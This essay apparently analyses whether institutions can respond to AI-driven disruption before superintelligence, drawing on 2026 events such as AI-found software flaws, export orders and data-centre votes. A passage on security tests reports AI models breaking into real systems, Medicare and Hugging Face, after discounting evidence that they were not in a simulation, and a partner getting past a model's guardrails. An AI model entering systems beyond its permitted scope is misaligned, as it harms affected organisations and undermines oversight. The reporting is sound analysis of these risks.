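They cautiously estimate that the cost of running a fixed task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 65,536 over eight years, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000.

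The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $1 billion workload after four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | $62.5 million | $3.9 million |
| 4× | $3.9 million | $15,000 |
| 10× | $100,000 | $10 |

The price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has recently fallen more than fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of 5–10× a year and, on another set of tests, 13×. Some of this decline comes from suppliers undercutting each other, which can't go on indefinitely. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a medium-sized company could afford a project in eight years that only a large government could fund today.

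As an example of what AI can already do, they cite moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If a job like that cost $100,000 now and the price fell fourfold each year, it would cost about $1.50 after eight years. At that price, a business that isn't confident AI will work can still try the job a hundred times and keep the best result, provided it has a cheap way to tell which is best.

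Even if AI costs nothing to run, regulators still have to approve medical AI, and firms still have to find out which of their tasks AI does reliably. But cheap AI lets people start new firms designed around it, as the owners of new factories in the 1920s could design them for electric power from the beginning. Established firms would then face competitors that had never depended on older ways of working. Forethought points out that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough, so diffusion that had looked slow for ten years could be nearly complete two years later.

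Genewein and colleagues caution that tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, although that would increase the pressure to automate them. They add that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, and that much useful work may require those systems. They also say that in contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI could lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, so that neither side spends less.

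Such contests also show why average adoption is a poor guide to destabilisation. An AI that can shut down power grids could do enormous damage if just one hostile intelligence agency used it, even if it never reached a quarter of businesses. The Census and Gallup figures are useful for assessing mass unemployment, which requires many employers to act, but almost useless for assessing military or criminal use.

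### Laboratories adopt first

Progress towards superintelligence could be fast even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, because AI companies can be the first to use their own systems. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the normal-technology view with the scenario *AI 2027*, identifies the role of wider adoption as a basic difference between the two. In *AI 2027*, a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research and real-world use to drive each other, with people having to adopt each advance before the next can build on it.

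Most of the usual delays in adopting AI are short inside an AI company. Its researchers can use a new model through a rough interface months before it becomes a product. They understand the system unusually well, and their managers want them to use it. No regulator has to approve an AI that edits the company's own training code. If an edit is bad, the next experiment may reveal it, and no customer is harmed.

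Chan and colleagues report that the share of research work at Anthropic that AI did without close supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Across the American workforce, AI use rose only gradually in 2026. The two measures aren't equivalent, but national surveys alone would not have shown the larger change at Anthropic.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI improving itself would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their argument is stronger for deploying than for building, because a company's research is slowed by limits on chips, electricity and time for experiments, not by rules such as hospitals' approval requirements. Researchers already try to estimate those limits with growth models of automated research. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that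 their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

The speed gains that programmers lose to other work are a better reason to doubt that laboratories are racing ahead. An AI company can skip advertising and customer support for its research code, which needs only a few users, but a research team that writes code 2.8 times as fast still has to decide what to try, run the experiments and interpret the results.

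Kapoor and colleagues tested that part of the work directly by asking leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers on it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with an easily checked answer, where it has improved rapidly, and its results on long, messy tasks without one. In AI research, it is easier to check whether a model's error rate has fallen than whether a new direction for the field is a good one. These are first results, which they plan to update as models improve. A company might still get a long way by having AI do the checkable parts while a few people choose the direction.

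The consequences for the assumption depend on both speeds:

| | Fast progress in laboratories | Slow progress in laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow diffusion** | Superintelligence arrives in a society that AI has barely changed | Society changes over decades and may adapt without destabilisation |
| **Fast diffusion** | Disruption and superintelligence come close together, so the response lag decides | Disruption comes years before superintelligence, leaving time to change the path |

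Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast belongs in the top right cell, apart from their doubt that superintelligence will ever exist. The evidence for slow diffusion fits the top left cell, where the assumption holds, equally well. Barriers that protect workers from disruption can also remove a warning. Suppose a company could build superintelligence in 2031, but AI won't cause mass unemployment until 2036 because employers are slow to reorganise. Voters would see no wave of job losses before superintelligence arrived. If employers moved faster and the losses came in 2028, voters and governments would have three years to react.

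Slow diffusion could still hold back the laboratories if, as Sterri and Skjelbred argue, the laboratories need profitable products to keep their investors. So far, it hasn't held them back much. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, although most firms hardly use AI. These companies have been able to rely on a minority of heavy users and on investors who are paying for expected rather than present demand.

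The companies can also choose how to divide their chips between customers and research. Genewein and colleagues mention that a large share of future computing power might go to AI research instead of serving users, which would make costs for users fall more slowly than they calculated. A company that made this choice would slow the spread of AI through the economy while speeding up its own research. AI would then seem to be losing momentum to anyone tracking prices and adoption surveys, even though superintelligence was getting closer.

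## Measurements of how fast institutions respond

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a thought experiment in which the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happen within ten years of 1925. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

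MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which AI speeds up research but people still need time to learn, argue and agree, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, people would also think and negotiate ten times as fast, and history would take the same course. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

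One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Part of the reason may have been a rule that the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a wait that a more intelligent AI wouldn't shorten.

If AI speeds up research more than it speeds up institutions, a response that would have come before superintelligence can come after it. Suppose superintelligence would arrive ten years after AI first destabilises society, and institutions take three years to respond. If everything happens ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives after one year and the response takes less than four months, so it is still in time. If only research speeds up, superintelligence arrives after one year but the response still takes three, so it comes two years too late.

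AI would speed up research unevenly, with more progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Chan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this could favour threats over defences. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both act as fast as AI allows, although defenders may still have to wait for their own organisations to make decisions.

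### From three days to 13 years

The UN's work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, is among the slowest responses to AI. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drawing up rules and gave themselves two more years. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that this agreement followed 13 years of discussion. *Killer robots* (KPBS, 2026) reports that the rules could still be optional.

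Brazil's ambassador complained that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Geneva talks are also slow because they work by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that every other country accepts. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have repeatedly blocked negotiations on a binding treaty, which more than 120 countries support. Much of the 13 years therefore reflects disagreement that faster drafting would hardly have shortened.

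HAWK seems to be an opposite case. It was a candidate for a US digital signature standard, and its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. Computers use digital signatures to check that a website or message is genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standards competition the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

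However, Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, so their response took between one and two months rather than a day. The decision was also easy to carry out, since nobody was using HAWK and one team could withdraw it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that several earlier attacks had come close, which probably helped the designers judge the new one. They could have made HAWK secure again, but it would have been too inefficient to compete.

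Replacing cryptography already in use takes much longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent eight years on the competition that produced its first quantum-resistant standards, which it issued in 2024. The internet company Cloudflare aims to finish switching to quantum-resistant cryptography in 2029. In *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, Cloudflare expects the newer signature schemes still competing to arrive too late for that switch.

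Institutions can respond within days when someone has the authority to order it. In October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency gave other federal agencies about three days to patch a Windows flaw that attackers were already using, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Companies usually take longer. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security firm Synack took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw in 2024 and 38 days in 2025.

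| Response | Time taken | Main influence on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies patch a Windows flaw | Three-day deadline | A government order |
| US regulator meets about a covid vaccine | Almost a month after trial results | Possibly a public notice rule |
| Synack's customers fix a flaw | 38 days on average | Staff time and testing |
| HAWK's designers withdraw it | One to two months after a private warning | One team's decision |
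| NIST issues quantum-resistant standards | Eight years | Public review of rival designs |
| Governments agree to draft rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years | Consensus rule and opposition from military powers |

These cases aren't a representative sample, and none involves a court or a legislature, but they suggest that the number of parties who have to agree matters at least as much as the difficulty of the technical problem. If superintelligence came 18 months after AI took over AI research, as in the faster growth estimates, the first four responses would be in time. The last two would be too late even if it took seven and a half years.

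Governments could limit AI development as quickly as in the first case or as slowly as in the last. A president who already had the legal power to halt a training run could use it within days. A treaty to halt every such run could be slow because it would need the consent of the governments that most want to continue.

### Software security as a test

The best measurements of how well people adapt to AI come from software security, because security teams around the world record flaws, patches and attacks in public lists. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 48,244 in all of 2025.

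Specialists had expected fewer. In June, an international association of security teams raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the rise mostly to AI tools that search for flaws on their own. Some of the rise has other causes, such as record-keepers adding old flaws to their lists.

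So far, the share of these flaws that attackers have exploited has stayed near 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Attackers don't seem to favor flaws found by AI. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck's researcher attributed to AI, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

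If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total grows, more flaws are exploited. At 1.4% in both years, the number rises from about 675 in 2025 to 1,400 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws but also finds an increase, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

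The share may also rise later, because attackers have had little time to use many of the flaws published in the autumn. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. These figures don't measure the number of victims, and a single flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of companies.

Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that software makers had already disclosed and patched (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers may be using AI to work out what an update fixed by comparing the program before and after it. Each patch therefore protects customers who install it promptly but gives attackers a clue about how to break into the systems of those who don't. In one case, AI found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. A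 company that took 38 days to install the fix would have been vulnerable to that attack for more than a month.

### Who has adapted, and who hasn't

Microsoft has responded very quickly to a sharp rise in the number of software flaws being found, which it attributes to language models. It fixed 163 flaws in April 2026 and 1,415 in October, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). The October total was almost nine times April's and exceeded the total for all of 2025.

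The work then passes to Microsoft's customers, who often have to test updates before installing them across a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) cites research in which 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid the monthly release. Customers can cope partly by setting priorities. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws so far that year, and quotes a researcher's advice to patch those first. This is much harder to do for flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

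Open-source projects have had more trouble. Anyone can use and modify their code, and volunteers maintain much of it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to search these projects for flaws and lets partners such as Microsoft use Mythos on their own software. By early November Glasswing had reported 37,966 findings in open-source software, but its public ledger listed only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

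Most of the 37,966 security flaws had not reached the people who could fix them. The ledger listed 7,349, or 5,276 after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to maintainers, who had not yet fixed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. At that pace, clearing the 4,866 would take more than 50 years.

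These figures make the response look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Some reports also don't need a fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities.

However, false alarms also use up maintainers' time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, according to Mynavi News' *AnthropicのAI「Claude Mythos」、1カ月で1万件超の脆弱性発見 修正作業追いつかず* (2026). Anthropic's own staff fell behind too, and by October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found. Checking also took longer than discovery in its cryptography research. Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely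 used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to confirm that it worked.

AI has made software flaws easy to find, and defenders now lack people to check the reports, write the fixes and install them. A rich company that controls its own code can overcome much of this shortage with money and more AI, but a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings can't, even though banks and hospitals may depend on it. Because attackers can choose their targets, the response times of the slowest defenders may matter more than the average.

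Software is also an unusually easy case. Companies can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but it takes much longer to distribute vaccines, retrain workers or build power stations. Security teams' success in avoiding disaster so far is therefore only weak evidence that society could adapt to an AI-designed virus or mass unemployment.

### Proposals for faster adaptation

Some researchers study how society could live with dangerous AI abilities once they are widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, starts from the premise that restricting an ability becomes harder as it gets cheaper and more developers have it. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying the damage. With AI phone scams, for example, police could prosecute the scammers, banks could delay unusual payments,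 and insurers could repay victims.

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an AI system first has a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. She wants governments and companies to use this time to build defences, because she doubts they can restrict access to such abilities for long.

The length of the buffer depends on why the ability is scarce. Suppose a type of cyberattack costs $10 million in computing power and becomes a serious danger to the public once it costs $10,000. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the buffer lasts about five years. But if the ability comes with each new general-purpose model, defenders may have only until someone publishes a comparable model. A May 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best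 closed ones. Four months is long enough for a company that takes 38 days to fix a flaw to complete about three rounds of repairs, but too short to build a vaccine factory.

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a buffer. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said in May it would make models of this kind generally available only after developing stronger safeguards. A company can lengthen the buffer by holding back its own model, but it has no control over when competitors release theirs.

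AI could also speed up institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI systems that check arguments, make forecasts and advise on policy. AI negotiators could exchange secrets on behalf of rival governments, report only the final deal and delete everything else. More immediately, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change the procurement and security rules that keep civil servants from using the best models for sensitive work. Chan and colleagues also recommend using AI in policymaking and preparing emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI.

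AI tools can shorten only some parts of a response. Suppose a law takes three years, one for research and drafting and two for public debate, votes and court challenges. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times as fast, the law still takes about 25 months. A legislature could save more time by passing the law in advance and letting a regulator activate it when AI companies automate a certain share of their research. The regulator would need reliable measurements of that share from inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues consider current measurements incomplete and uneven.

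Better tools also won't help much if leaders ignore them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and ideology, and might choose AI advice in the same way. An AI negotiator might not have persuaded Russia and the United States to give up autonomous weapons they wanted to build, though it might have made them less reluctant by finding a way to verify an agreement.

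Some agreements have to be made early, however fast the negotiators can work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. A country that had already won the race to superintelligence would no longer have this reason to share.

### Coping with harm or changing AI development

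The timing test covers only changes to how people develop AI, so the 38 days that Synack's customers take to fix a flaw provide almost no evidence about the test's response lag. Patches reduce the harm that AI does without slowing the companies that build more powerful systems. A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave companies free to train larger models, because it would restrict only how armies use AI.

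Successful adaptation can help the assumption hold. If power companies repair their software before a cyberattack causes a crisis, voters have less reason to demand limits on AI development. Companies that buy AI to find flaws in their own software also help pay for the next model.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's capabilities can increase within a given period, which would both slow development and give everyone else more time to prepare. Delaying a model's release slows development less, even if it gives defenders the same amount of time, because the company can still use the model in its own research.

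## Cases in which AI's effects have slowed, sped up or redirected AI development

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a private letter. The letter barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5, or the closely related Mythos 5, without government permission. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department eased the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland call the order the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

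The government was reacting to what the models could do. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos, the flaw-finding model behind Project Glasswing, with guardrails that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Officials said a partner had found a way around the guardrails. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had similar ones. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days earlier the company had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but that it didn't think this order followed a fair, fact-based process.

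The response came within days and did not depend on an attacker using Fable 5 first. It mainly restricted permission to use the model, but it also affected staff, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Losing customers for 18 days reduced Anthropic's revenue, and researchers' loss of the tool could also have slowed work on the next model. The effect on research was probably small, since the research group Epoch AI lists a new Anthropic model on 30 June and a stronger one on 24 July.

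OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Epoch AI dates the release to 9 July, about two weeks later. OpenAI said it didn't want this arrangement to become normal.

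Earlier in June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Mythos and similar systems, and notes that a previous draft asked for 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise licensing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump refused to sign the first version because he didn't want to slow innovation. The White House keeps the standards for these reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

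A government review of a new model delays customers more than developers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the government examined GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated as having a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI could keep working on Astra's successors during the review, and Altman said the company had far more capable models coming soon.

The reviews have also changed who sees new models first. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK government's AI testing institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it has lost only some of its access. The events of that summer delayed the companies by a few weeks and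 gave the US government lasting influence over how they release models.

### Break-ins during security tests

Several companies' models have entered real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed both the error and the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The same summer, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

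In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning new rules.

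The government did not learn of the break-in until about three of those five months had passed. The response lag therefore includes the time an incident stays secret, which a faster parliament could not shorten. A rule requiring companies to report break-ins within a few days could have cut the total lag by more than half.

In the United States, the Hugging Face hack prompted new bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency work out how to track and control AI agents. Its sponsors announced it on 9 September, citing the hack as their reason.

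The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. They also agreed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, as had happened over the summer.

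The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. One company could comply with a year-long audit on its premises, and another with a week-long review of its documents. If the audits are serious, the break-ins will have changed the safety conditions under which companies build AI. There is no sign that the break-ins have slowed AI development.

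### Pressure from inside the companies

In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower progress in AI capabilities. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed. Two days later, Trump dismissed the idea and called the prospect of an AI takeover a "hoax".

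By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). AI companies employ thousands of people, so a handful of departures barely reduces their research staff. The departures might even make the work less safe, since the people most likely to resign over safety are also the most likely to object to a risky decision. The resignations seem to have mattered more as publicity, because they helped make AI risk a national political subject within a few weeks, which years of academic papers had not done.

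Some companies have since let outsiders look more closely at their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), but it can ask them to delay publication. These assessors can't stop a training run, but they could shorten the response lag by telling the public about a problem that a company would otherwise have kept quiet for months.

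Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a minimum perplexity that companies could go below only after proving their safeguards.

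Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. For example, a company could speed up AI research by training its model to run experiments far better than before, while keeping the model's perplexity exactly at the limit.

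A limit of this kind would directly affect the path to superintelligence, whereas most safety measures affect only how companies release their models. So far the exchange has produced a proposal, some data and an objection. The companies involved also compete with each other, and each would presumably prefer a measure that makes its own next model look acceptable.

### Votes against data centres

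Voters have mostly objected to data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) gives the same total, though some trackers count as many as 47. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

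Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development and that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. People complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These problems come from building and running AI, so they would grow with the number of data centres even if the models never improved or took anyone's job.

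A group that opposes data centres says the industry and its allies spent about 100 times as much as local campaigners. If that is even roughly right, money did not decide these votes. Opponents of data centres succeeded with much less than opponents of nuclear power had after Chernobyl.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Officials elsewhere may now refuse projects without waiting for a ballot.

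Many of the measures are weaker than a ban. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. At the other extreme, one measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

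Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that communities had enacted more than 300 local data center bans, but that these had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts developers expect to bring online by 2027.

An earlier count looks much more serious. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes research by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Between March and June 2025, the group found, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine, worth $98 billion in all, compared with $64 billion in the previous eleven months or so. But Data Center Watch counts all kinds of opposition, not only bans, and it relies on public documents such as news reports, so more media attention would raise the total. Construction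 was also booming, which gave people more projects to oppose. Neither count shows how much computing power the country lost, because a company refused a site in one county may build in the next.

The limits may affect the kind of data centre that companies build. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their much larger ones face delays. Matching a one-gigawatt campus would take 40 sites of 25 megawatts. Companies can spread work for customers across many sites fairly easily, but training a single model works best when the chips are close together. Such limits could therefore hold back the largest training runs more than they hold back everyday use.

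A state government could have a much larger effect than any town. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. An unsourced estimate in City News Service's *Weekend Buzz* (2026) puts Texas's share of planned expansion at about a quarter. That would be 9.5 of 38 gigawatts, four times what local bans have delayed. This is an upper bound, because a moratorium would probably exempt many projects that already have permits. City News Service also reports that AI companies are looking for sites overseas. If they find them, the votes will have moved AI development abroad without slowing it much.

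### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections. More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to a poll that Capital B cites. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide many races apart from some local ones. Both could be right, since voters can care a great deal about data centres without changing which party they vote for.

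The elections matter for AI development mainly because of what Congress might now pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
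| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal safety standards, and limits on the growth of capabilities if the regulator orders them | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act would affect the path to superintelligence most directly. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop new models, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The act would also cover models used only internally, so a developer could not avoid the tests by not releasing its best system.

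The bill would give the government emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. If AI took over AI research on the day of the signing, the faster growth estimates would also put superintelligence at around September 2028, so only the emergency powers could make much difference.

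None of the three bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an earlier package of eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The new bills are harder to enact, because Trump would have to sign them or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

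The range of proposals that politicians will consider has changed. In June, the leading bipartisan draft would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. In December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, and one would let a regulator set a speed limit. Security incidents, resignations and the elections all happened in between, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

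### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November, two days after the elections, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) lists three of investors' worries about AI: how companies would finance their spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. The first two are ordinary doubts about an expensive investment, and only the third is a reaction to AI's effects on society.

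The worst week came later, and by 20 November the Nasdaq was 18% below its October record. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had lost almost half their value, according to Heffernan (2026), in *Anthropic Is Trading, the AI Sell-Off Is Noise and Demand Is Rising*. Nvidia also faced company-specific problems, as its chief executive had resigned and California's attorney general was investigating whether its advanced chips had reached China. AND Magazine's *Morning Brief* (2026) describes wider pressure on markets from high inflation and an expected rise in interest rates, which would have hurt technology shares even without the towns' votes against data centres.

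Share prices could help separate the two causes. If investors mainly feared local opposition, companies that still needed permission to build should have lost more value than companies with finished data centres, whereas doubts about whether AI will ever be profitable should have hurt both groups. National Law Review reports early signs that sites with approval and power are becoming more valuable, which suggests that investors have noticed the opposition.

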